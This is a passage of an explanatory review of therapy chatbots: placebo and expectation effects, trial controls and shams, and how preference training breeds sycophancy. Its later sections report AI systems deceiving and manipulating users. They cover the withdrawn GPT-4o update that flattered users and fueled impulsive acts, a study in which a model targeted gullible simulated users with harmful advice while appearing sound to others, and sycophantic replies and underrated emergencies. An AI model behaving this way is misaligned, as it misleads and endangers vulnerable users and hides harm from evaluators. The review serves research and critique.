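Horing and colleagues found a placebo effect with text but not with the animated character, Dr. Halsey, the reverse of what they had expected. Most of the difference came from the untreated students, who improved much more with Dr. Halsey than with text. Anxiety may be part of the reason. It rose by about 8 points, on a scale from 20 to 80, among students who learned from text that they would get nothing, but not among those who heard it from Dr. Halsey. Perhaps seeing a face made the news less upsetting. If so, some of the 7.4 points reflects disappointment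 among the untreated students rather than relief from the pill.

Chance could also explain the pattern, because the groups had only 9 to 17 students each. When students rated their pain from memory after each test, the pill seemed to help with both formats. The results therefore suggest that people can get some pain relief from a placebo when a computer delivers all the instructions, but they are too weak to show that animated characters prevent placebo effects. The researchers dropped a planned human comparison for practical reasons, so we can't tell whether a person would have done better.

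The students also knew that a university laboratory had set up the computer and chosen the pill. They may have trusted the computer because of the researchers, much as a patient may trust a hospital's chatbot because of the hospital. People have less reason of this kind to trust an app from an unfamiliar company, and none of the experiments here tested how much trust in the institution matters.

Warm wording may matter less than it seems. *Testing the Boundaries for Expectation Effects in Health and Disease* (Pontén, 2022) describes an experiment in which 30 healthy people learned online about a fake pain-relief machine. Half received empathetic messages and half neutral ones. They then tried the machine in a laboratory, where staff spoke as little as possible. Both groups had a placebo effect, so empathy was not necessary. With about 15 people in each group, though, the experiment could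 have detected only a large advantage for the empathetic messages. It also varied the tone of the messages, not who people believed had sent them.

### Why ratings can change without symptoms

Another pain experiment measured how people responded to an artificial figure and how much pain they felt themselves. In *Context-Dependent Placebo Hypoalgesia Through Observational Learning*, White, Watson and colleagues had 47 people watch a man undergo painful stimulation with and without a placebo cream. Sometimes they watched the man, and sometimes an animated copy that reproduced his face and movements. The viewers then went through the same procedure.

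Without the cream, viewers rated the man's pain at about 72 out of 100 and the copy's at about 52. Yet the cream reduced the viewers' own pain by about 3 points on average, whichever figure they had watched, and differences in empathy did not explain the size of the placebo effect. People evidently felt less for an artificial figure but still learned from it that the cream worked. The parallel with care is loose, because this was the viewers' empathy for the figure, whereas patients judge a carer's empathy for them.

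The same distinction may apply to chatbots. An empathy rating is a judgment about the carer, so it can naturally change when people learn that the carer is a program. Relief from pain or anxiety depends more on whether people expect the treatment to work and whether they do the exercises, and the label may change neither. Time probably matters as well. Someone who reads a single reply has little to go on besides the words and the label, but after nine weeks of treatment they can also judge by how they feel.

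This explanation is incomplete because the label in Rubin's studies changed people's reported emotions as well as their opinion of the reply. Believing that an AI wrote a reply may therefore take away some immediate comfort, which may be most of what someone wants when they open a chatbot during a bad night. Rubin and colleagues studied reactions to individual replies, and Hlynsson and colleagues studied symptoms over weeks. Neither team tested whether people who get less comfort from each reply recover more slowly.

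## How much of a therapy chatbot's benefit comes from expectation

The experiments on believed source varied who people thought was writing to them, but users of a therapy chatbot also believe that they are getting a treatment and that it will help. A waitlist comparison can't show how much this belief contributes, because the chatbot also gives users therapeutic exercises and something to talk to every day. Any of the three could explain why they improve more than people on the waitlist.

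### The Therabot trial

In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of their generative chatbot, Therabot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. For four weeks, 106 participants could use Therabot on their phones, responding to its prompts about how they were feeling or starting a conversation at any time. The other 104 were on a waitlist.

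Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression. That figure compares the same people before and after using Therabot, so it includes any recovery that would have happened anyway. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, also gives results for the waitlist group. The table shows how far each group's scores fell on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

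| Time since the start | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| Eight weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

After four weeks, people on the waitlist had improved 43% as much as people with Therabot, and after eight, 53% as much. At four weeks, the Therabot group's average score had fallen 3.5 points more than the waitlist's. This is a standardized mean difference of about 0.58, since individual changes had a standard deviation of about 6. Researchers regard a fall of 5 points as clinically meaningful. The Therabot group's average fall was larger than that, but its advantage over the waitlist was smaller.

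This is good evidence that having Therabot helped, but it doesn't show that the therapeutic content was responsible. Some of the gap may come from disappointment among people on the waitlist who had hoped for a chatbot. Therabot's users also had some human attention. Sohn, Ha and colleagues report in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots* that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. That is probably too little contact to explain much of the difference.

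### Chatbots against other programs and materials

The earliest randomized trial of a mental health chatbot had a simple active control, meaning that the comparison group was also given something to do. According to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, college students either used Woebot for two weeks or received only information. Depression fell more with Woebot (a standardized mean difference of about 0.44), but anxiety did not clearly differ between the groups. Students probably expected less from reading material than from a new program that wrote back, so this control removed only part of the effect of expectation.

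Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. They randomly assigned 185 adults to the therapy chatbot ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone, and analyzed results for 147. ChatMind led people through structured sessions of solution-focused therapy, which looks for small steps that would improve a person's situation. The ChatGPT group had unstructured conversations. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have three sessions a week for three weeks.

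Depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind (SMD 0.47) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (SMD 0.44) than with questionnaires alone. Both differences were smaller than the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest important change. Neither chatbot had a clear effect on a second depression scale, which also covers how much depression interferes with daily life.

The therapy in ChatMind may have added to its benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the chatbots runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favor to 2.2 in ChatGPT's, so the trial could have missed an advantage almost as large as ChatMind's whole benefit. About a third of participants in each group did not complete the final survey. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had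 a more rigid format.

ChatGPT was also a poor placebo. Kuta and colleagues told people to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were an AI therapist, so both groups had similar reasons to expect help and may have received much of the same advice. Their similar results could mean that expectation produced most of the benefit, or that talking a problem through with any capable chatbot helps. Most participants viewed AI favourably at the start, and the most enthusiastic were the most likely to complete the final survey, so expectation may have had a larger effect here than it would among sceptical patients.

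*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of delivering the same therapeutic material to 540 US adults with raised anxiety or depression scores. One group used Limbic Care, an app whose chatbot teaches CBT exercises, adapts them to the user's problems and offers open-ended emotional support. The other group used a digital workbook with text, pictures and boxes to fill in. People in both groups chose a course on worry, low mood or sleep.

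Over six weeks, app users opened the app 2.4 times as often as workbook users opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than the workbook users' did. If a responsive AI raises expectations, and higher expectations relieve symptoms, the app users should have improved more. This is some evidence against a large benefit from either the novelty of AI or the extra contact. However, both groups knew they were getting CBT, so they may have expected similar benefits. The study also had no untreated group to show how many of them would have improved anyway.

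The result also bears on the trial of Kai, described earlier, which linked greater use to improvement but did not randomize use. In the workbook trial, people randomly assigned to the more engaging format used it more, but their symptoms did not improve more than the other group's. McFadyen and colleagues found more improvement in anxiety among people who chose the app's guided sessions, but those people may have been more motivated. The trial may also have overestimated the difference in use, because people could print the workbook and complete it on paper.

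### Pooled results by type of control

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared trials that used passive controls with trials that used active controls in a meta-analysis of 29 trials, *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*. The passive controls were waitlists, no treatment and questionnaires alone. In the table, positive numbers favor the chatbot.

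| Symptom and type of control | Trials | SMD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, passive | 12 | 0.49 | 0.29 to 0.69 |
| Depression, active | 15 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| Anxiety, passive | 12 | 0.28 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Anxiety, active | 13 | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.39 |

If expectation and contact produced most of the benefit, chatbots should show a much smaller benefit over active controls than over inactive ones. The benefit over active controls was slightly smaller for anxiety and slightly larger for depression, but chance could explain both differences.

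This comparison can't settle the question because "active" covers too many kinds of control. Gong and colleagues include other treatments, attention controls and psychological placebos, but also usual care, which for many people with mild depression means no care. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of reviews, lists a similar mixture in one meta-analysis of 18 trials, of which five used a waitlist, four used books, two used usual care and one used therapy in virtual reality. Expectation may therefore explain all of a chatbot's advantage over usual care, and a chatbot that only matches virtual reality therapy may still be an excellent treatment.

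Sohn and colleagues sorted controls more finely, into three groups: waitlist or assessment alone, information or attention, and other active treatments. Across their 39 trials, chatbots reduced depression by an SMD of 0.31 and anxiety by 0.28, and the type of control again made no clear difference. But they rated 35 of the trials as having a high risk of bias, chiefly because participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own symptoms. An active control removes the effect of expectation only if people expect as much from it as from the chatbot, and people who know they were given a leaflet probably expect less.

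The closest thing to a placebo in these reviews is another conversational program. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a 2026 meta-analysis of studies with university students, found that chatbots reduced depression by an SMD of 0.41 compared with inactive or low-intensity controls. It separately analyzed two comparisons of MYLO, a program that asks questions to help people think through a problem, with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns users' statements back into questions. MYLO had no reliable advantage for depression or anxiety. This would be expected if being asked questions by a computer were enough, but with two comparisons the confidence interval for depression includes a large difference in either direction.

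The difference between the effects on depression and anxiety is weak evidence that expectation doesn't explain the whole benefit. In a 2026 meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, AI chatbots reduced depression by an SMD of 0.40 but had almost no effect on anxiety (0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.15). Anxiety is one of the symptoms that expectation influences most readily, as the hidden sedative experiment showed. If the chatbots worked mainly by raising expectations, anxiety would probably have improved more.

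### Improvement on digital placebos

Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2026) studied people who received a digital placebo. In *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms*, they combined 30 trials of apps, websites and other software, with 5,680 participants in total. Some placebos replaced the therapy with general health information. Others were locked versions of the real program, with little more than a questionnaire and an introductory video.

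Depression scores in the placebo groups fell by 0.44 standard deviations on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. The improvement was 0.69 among people with diagnosed psychiatric disorders and 0.30 among people who were not patients. It also varied widely between trials, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.37, so the true improvement in a new trial could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.2.

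This improvement is a placebo response rather than a placebo effect, because it is measured against people's own earlier scores. Hosono and colleagues acknowledge that they had no untreated groups, so they could not separate it from the natural course of depression. People with higher scores at the start improved more, which regression to the mean would also produce. The same caution applies to the team's earlier review of anxiety. In *Magnitude of the Digital Placebo Effect and Its Moderators*, Hosono, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2025) combined 32 trials and found an average improvement of 0.28, which they called a placebo effect although they had calculated it in the same way.

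Borrowing an untreated group from another study doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate depends on which study is used. People on the Therabot waitlist improved by 2.63 points, or 0.44 standard deviations of the change in their scores. Subtracting that from the digital placebo response would give a placebo effect of zero. But the untreated group in Kuta's trial got slightly worse, so subtracting its result would give a placebo effect larger than 0.44. The Therabot participants were unwell enough to have plenty of room to improve, while Kuta and colleagues recruited people who were not seeking treatment.

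The 2026 review offers weak evidence that belief in the sham was not the main cause of the improvement. Participants given the sham improved by 0.47 in the nine trials that did not blind them, by 0.54 in trials that blinded both participants and investigators, and by 0.35 in trials that blinded only participants. If belief were the main cause, people who could tell they had the inferior program should have improved less than those who could not. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that they did.

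The best current guess comes from outside digital care. The Cochrane review described earlier found that placebos improved self-rated outcomes by an SMD of 0.26 compared with no treatment. If a therapy chatbot produced a placebo effect of the same size, it would account for a little under half of Therabot's advantage over its waitlist, and about half of the 0.49 effect that Gong and colleagues found against passive controls. But most of the placebos in the Cochrane review were given with a noncommittal explanation, and a chatbot that promises to help and checks in every day might produce a larger placebo effect.

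### A design that separates content, belief and contact

Researchers could directly measure how much of a therapy chatbot's benefit comes from expectation by using a balanced placebo design, which psychologists have used to separate the effects of alcohol from the effects of thinking one has drunk it. Some people would use the real chatbot and others a sham, and researchers would tell half of each group that they were using the real one and the other half that they were using something else. An untreated group would show how much people improve without either chatbot.

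For a chatbot, this means five groups. The table gives invented figures for how many points each group improves on a depression scale.

| What people receive | Presented as therapy | Presented as ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Real therapy chatbot | 8 | 6 |
| Sham chatbot | 5 | 3 |

People who receive nothing improve by 2 points. A waitlist trial would compare the 8 with the 2 and report a benefit of 6 points. The other groups show where those 6 points come from:

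- **Content:** the real chatbot beats the sham by 3 points when both are presented as therapy (8 − 5).
- **Belief:** presenting the sham as therapy instead of ordinary chat adds 2 points (5 − 3).
- **Contact:** having the sham to chat with, without thinking of it as therapy, adds 1 point over nothing (3 − 2).

Belief therefore accounts for a third of the benefit. The placebo effect, which is the difference between sham therapy and no treatment, is 5 − 2 = 3 points. It includes the effect of contact as well as belief.

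In this example, the therapy label adds 2 points with either program, but in practice its effect may depend on the program. Suppose people who think they are just chatting don't bother with the exercises, so the real chatbot presented as ordinary chat yields 4 points instead of 6. The label then adds 4 points with the real chatbot (8 − 4) but still 2 with the sham. Expectation would account for two-thirds of the 6-point benefit if measured with the real chatbot and one-third if measured with the sham, because 2 of the points require both the belief and the exercises. This is plausible, since anxious patients who expect more from CBT tend to do more of their homework.

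Existing trials fill in only parts of the table. The Therabot trial had groups equivalent to the 8 and the 2. The escitalopram trial in social anxiety gave everyone the real drug under two descriptions, like the 8 and the 6, but had no placebo groups. The six-arm Swedish trial varied the label on written feedback, but the label only identified who wrote the feedback, and participants still knew the course was treatment.

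A full trial would be large but feasible. If individual improvements have a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the Therabot trial, researchers would need about 280 people across the four chatbot groups for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect of belief. That is fewer than McFadyen and colleagues recruited, though researchers would also need people for the untreated group and to make up for dropouts. Testing whether the label has a 2-point larger effect with the real chatbot than with the sham would take about four times as many people.

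Keeping the two beliefs apart would be harder. The Basel smartphone trial with 132 students, described earlier, shows how an attempt can fail. Stalujanis and colleagues predicted that belief in the program would be highest among students given both the explanation and the false feedback, and lowest among those given neither. Instead, belief declined least in those two groups. The researchers also kept staff contact to a minimum, mostly standard messages, which suits a test of software but removes one of the usual sources of confidence.

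Expectation is harder to study with a chatbot because participants can judge the chatbot for themselves. Someone told that it is for ordinary chat will soon suspect that it is therapy if it keeps asking for evidence against their negative thoughts. Researchers would need to ask participants several times what they thought they were using and how much they expected from it. Otherwise, finding no difference between groups could mean either that expectation does not matter or that nobody believed the label.

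### What could serve as a sham chatbot

A sugar pill works as a control because researchers know which ingredient they have left out, but a chatbot may help through the conversation itself. Druart and colleagues explain that a good control may have to match the chatbot's appearance, notifications, level of interaction, and the time and attention it provides, while leaving out whatever is supposed to make it work. A control that is too dull will make the chatbot look better than it is, and one that contains part of the treatment will hide a real benefit.

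One proposed placebo for a therapy chatbot is a chatbot that avoids personal subjects. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025) discusses a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI in which some people had personal conversations with a chatbot, some had non-personal ones and some could talk about anything. The commentary argues that the non-personal conversations were the best placebo because they provided contact with an AI without emotional support. The researchers used the open-ended conversations as their reference group, but those could also include emotional support.

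Small talk would be a reasonable way to measure the effect of contact but a poor sham for measuring the effect of belief, because few people with depression would accept that a chat about cooking was their treatment. Those who wanted help might also find it frustrating, and if the sham made them worse, the real chatbot would look more effective than it is. Others may find an ordinary conversation comforting or a welcome distraction, which would make the sham partly active.

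A writing task can also serve as the control condition. Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, randomly assigned 258 people to a single session with a relationship chatbot or to writing about a conflict in a way that helped them see it differently. The writing task controls for the benefit of thinking a problem through, which chatbot users also get. But writing of this kind is itself a psychological exercise, and the people doing it get no replies.

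The right sham depends on what the chatbot's makers think helps people. If they credit its CBT exercises, the sham could be an equally warm chatbot that listens and asks questions but never teaches an exercise. If they credit its empathy, the sham should teach the same exercises in a flat, impersonal style. The warm chatbot would be useless as a sham for testing empathy because it offers empathy too. The figure for "content" in the invented example therefore depends on the sham, and two honest trials of the same chatbot could reach different figures.

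Whichever sham researchers choose, they should check beforehand that people find it believable. Hosono and colleagues recommend pilot trials for this and want researchers to report how credible participants found the sham, how interactive it was, and what notifications and human support came with it. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a chatbot beat a convincing placebo or an unconvincing one.

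Druart and colleagues plan to find out how often trials of chatbots based on large language models meet such standards. They will search for studies published since January 2023 and record what each control group received, whether the researchers justified that choice, and who knew which group participants were in. Two reviewers will separately judge whether each study controlled for the placebo response and for the placebo effect, so a trial with a waitlist could be judged to control for natural recovery but not for expectation. They will also compare how often trials with different kinds of control report positive results, which could show whether weak controls go with favorable findings. Because they won't combine effect sizes, the review can't estimate how much improvement expectation adds.

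## How training leads chatbots to reassure too much, and whom that harms

By the time a trial tests a chatbot, its maker has already shaped how readily it comforts people. Companies train general chatbots partly on what users and paid raters like, and people tend to like hearing that they are right and that they will be fine. This training can therefore produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what pleases them even when it is less accurate.

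### How comforting replies become more frequent

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbots. Developers first show the model examples of good replies. The model then writes replies to many prompts, and developers score each reply and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

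People can't score millions of replies, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. If people choose the more comforting reply slightly more often, the reward model will score comforting replies slightly higher.

Even a slight preference can matter. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the model writes several replies to the same prompt. Training then makes each reply more or less likely according to its "advantage":

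advantage = (reply's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose someone with a tight chest asks a chatbot whether it is just stress, and four replies score 5.1, 5.0, 5.0 and 4.9, with the most comforting one at 5.1. That reply is 0.1 above the average, and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so its advantage is 0.1 ÷ 0.07, or about 1.4. If the scores had been 7, 5, 5 and 3, its advantage would have been the same, so training would boost it equally in both cases. Real replies differ in many other ways, which blurs the effect on any one prompt. Over thousands of prompts those differences tend to average out, leaving a steady preference for comfort.

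### How strongly people prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that human ratings contribute to the problem. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which are now long out of date. They also analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Other things being equal, the crowdworkers were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs. The effect was modest. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favored truthful replies.

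In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers had selected each agreeable reply from 4,096 attempts, so they were probably more persuasive than a chatbot's usual replies.

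Training against this reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage of training, so approval ratings can't be the only cause.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement. Telling someone their headache is probably harmless is not sycophantic if it probably is. They examined three sets of human ratings and recorded whether the preferred reply agreed with the user more or less than the alternative. The last two columns give differences in percentage points.

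| Who rated the replies | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference | Difference when the user made a wrong moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers for Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries, for Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | −2.3 |

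The overall preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's visitors, who rated answers to their own questions, clearly preferred agreement when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Paid annotators judging other people's conversations showed this preference much less or not at all. A worried user who clicks a thumbs-up button is more like a Chatbot Arena visitor than a paid annotator.

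Developers also use AI models to score replies, which can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness guide gave credit to replies that "validate their views" and marked down replies that challenged the user. The researchers then trained a small model on guides promoting each value and on guides promoting its opposite. The supportiveness guide produced 6 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than its opposite, compared with an average gap of 3 points across 20 values. The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 random values had mixed effects. Still, a company that asks for a supportive health chatbot could unintentionally get an agreeable one.

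### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Approval ratings contributed to this behavior. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

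In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably combined to cause the problem. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI made the changes at the same time and published no measurements of their separate effects, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

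OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they also relied on approval. A small group of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, promised changes to training and acknowledged that trying to be supportive can have unintended side effects.

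### Training that singles out susceptible users

A chatbot can have a good average rating even if it treats a few people badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model. In one set of conversations, it acted as a therapist to people tempted by things like drug use or violence. Another model simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up when the therapist supported the temptation. After a few rounds of training, the therapist encouraged the behavior.

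The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible users from character descriptions, which included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. It encouraged these users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

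Standard tests for sycophancy showed no change in this model, presumably because they contained few cues that would set off the harmful replies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to stop these replies, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is a reason to be wary of letting an AI bend the truth whenever it judges that doing so will help.

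Williams and colleagues' experiment shows that feedback from a small minority of users could be enough to train a chatbot to behave harmfully. They designed the feedback to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would give such feedback. With a health chatbot, the minority could be people who are desperate to hear that nothing is wrong and who click thumbs-up when they hear it.

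### Warmth and accuracy

Training a chatbot to sound warm can cause errors even when the training doesn't use approval ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on questions with checkable answers.

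The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the 7.4-point average comes from its main analysis. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when they stated a wrong belief along with the question.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so retraining alone did not explain the warm models' extra errors. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

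The result may not apply to every kind of warmth. The rewritten replies included validating language as well as empathy, so the models may have learned to validate from them. A reply can acknowledge that someone is frightened without agreeing that their chest pain is nothing. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues that models stop distinguishing the two when raters reward affirmation. All five models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better at acknowledging feelings without agreeing with mistaken beliefs.

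### How recent models compare

Recent models differ widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models 3,298 test messages written to draw out sycophantic agreement with claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify. The newest models were versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1. The best model agreed inappropriately in 0.18% of its replies, and the worst in 47.88%. Even the newest of these models now have successors, but the low scores show that a chatbot can avoid most of this behavior.

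Inappropriate agreement rose in every model when a one-paragraph profile of the user came just before the message, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The profiles in this test were invented, but many chatbots now remember details about their users, so a person who has confided in one for months may get less candid answers than a stranger would.

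Models also agreed more with users who seemed less open to disagreement. Without a profile, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% when users showed little openness and 14% when they showed a lot. Chatbots may therefore be especially likely to agree with someone who insists that their symptoms are nothing.

Pass-or-fail tests can miss milder forms of the problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of several generations of Google's Gemini models, found that 19% of replies passed the test but still scored high for sycophancy. A chatbot might decline to diagnose someone and then tell them they know their own body best. In the newest generation tested, more sycophantic replies tended to be less truthful (correlation 0.50).

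### Agreement that changes people's judgment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how this kind of agreement affects people who ask for advice. Across 11 models, chatbots approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, using only posts whose writers other members had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so these figures may not describe current models.

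The effects on people are less likely to go out of date. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed either to be sycophantic or not to be. After eight exchanges, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The experiment measured intentions right after the chat, so we don't know how many people later acted differently.

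People nevertheless trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), participants rated its replies 9% higher in quality. If a company trains on ratings like these, it will strengthen the behavior that distorted people's judgment.

In another experiment with 801 people, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the advice and others that an AI had. The label made no clear difference to how much the advice swayed them. In Rubin's experiments, described earlier, an AI label made replies seem less empathetic. Telling users that they are talking to an AI may therefore make a sycophantic reply less comforting without reducing its influence on their judgment.

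The effect could be worse for people who are losing touch with reality. *Position* discusses reports of users who told a chatbot that they were frightened or confused by their experiences. The chatbots kept affirming the users' interpretations instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. Relatives who read the conversations said the users had come to treat the supportive remarks as part of the evidence for their delusions. Such reports can't show how often this happens, or whether the same people would have become ill anyway.

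### Underrated emergencies

False reassurance about a physical symptom can keep someone from seeking urgent care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions, and asked it to choose among four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The tool chose too low a level in 33 of 64 replies (52%) to clear emergencies.

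That percentage comes from only two conditions. Worsening asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood, accounted for the rest. In one asthma case, the tool identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Underrating asthma is especially risky because patients can feel better while their airways stay narrow, as the placebo trial described earlier showed.

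Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argued that the 52% depends heavily on the test. They gave the basic versions of the same cases to six models released by early 2026. With the original instructions, the models underrated 17% of the emergency cases. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. But in all of those apparent failures, the model advised getting care the same day, which the scoring scale counted as a 24-to-48-hour recommendation. Many answers also told the patient what to check and when to go to an emergency department. Such advice is much safer than telling someone to wait two days, though it depends on a frightened person checking correctly.

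A newer comparison suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (November 2026) tested three chatbots on questions about breathing and lung problems. In the 50 high-risk replies from each chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The improvement is uncertain because the earlier studies used different cases and scoring.

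A chatbot's stated confidence does little to help patients spot these errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 replies that underrated a psychiatric emergency. The chatbots expressed high confidence in all 23, but also in 96% of their other replies. A confident tone can still strengthen a patient's expectations, whether or not the advice is right.

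Approval training may explain only a small part of these mistakes. If this training were the main cause, chatbots should mostly err toward reassurance, but ChatGPT Health also rated 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were. Ramaswamy and colleagues think it tended to choose ratings near the middle of the scale. In borderline cases, the tool changed its advice more often when the patient mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, which looks more like sycophancy. But only about half of all the changes they recorded were toward less urgent care.

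Irrelevant good news also seemed to make ChatGPT Health less likely to display a crisis-line banner. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none that also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

None of these studies followed real patients, so they can't show how many people have delayed care because of a chatbot.

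### Reassurance as a compulsion

Even accurate reassurance harms some people. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), unwanted thoughts cause intense anxiety, and people perform rituals to relieve it. Asking for reassurance can be one of these rituals.

Suppose a man keeps fearing that he hit a cyclist on his way home. He asks a chatbot whether he would have noticed, and it tells him he almost certainly would have. His anxiety drops, so he learns that asking relieves it. Because he never waits, he doesn't find out that the anxiety would have passed anyway. An hour later, he wonders whether the radio was too loud to hear a crash, and asks again.

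Health anxiety, a persistent worry about being ill, works in a similar way. *A Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Chatbot (Otis) for Health Anxiety Management* explains that seeking reassurance and avoiding feared things both maintain the anxiety, because people miss the chance to learn that they can cope with it.

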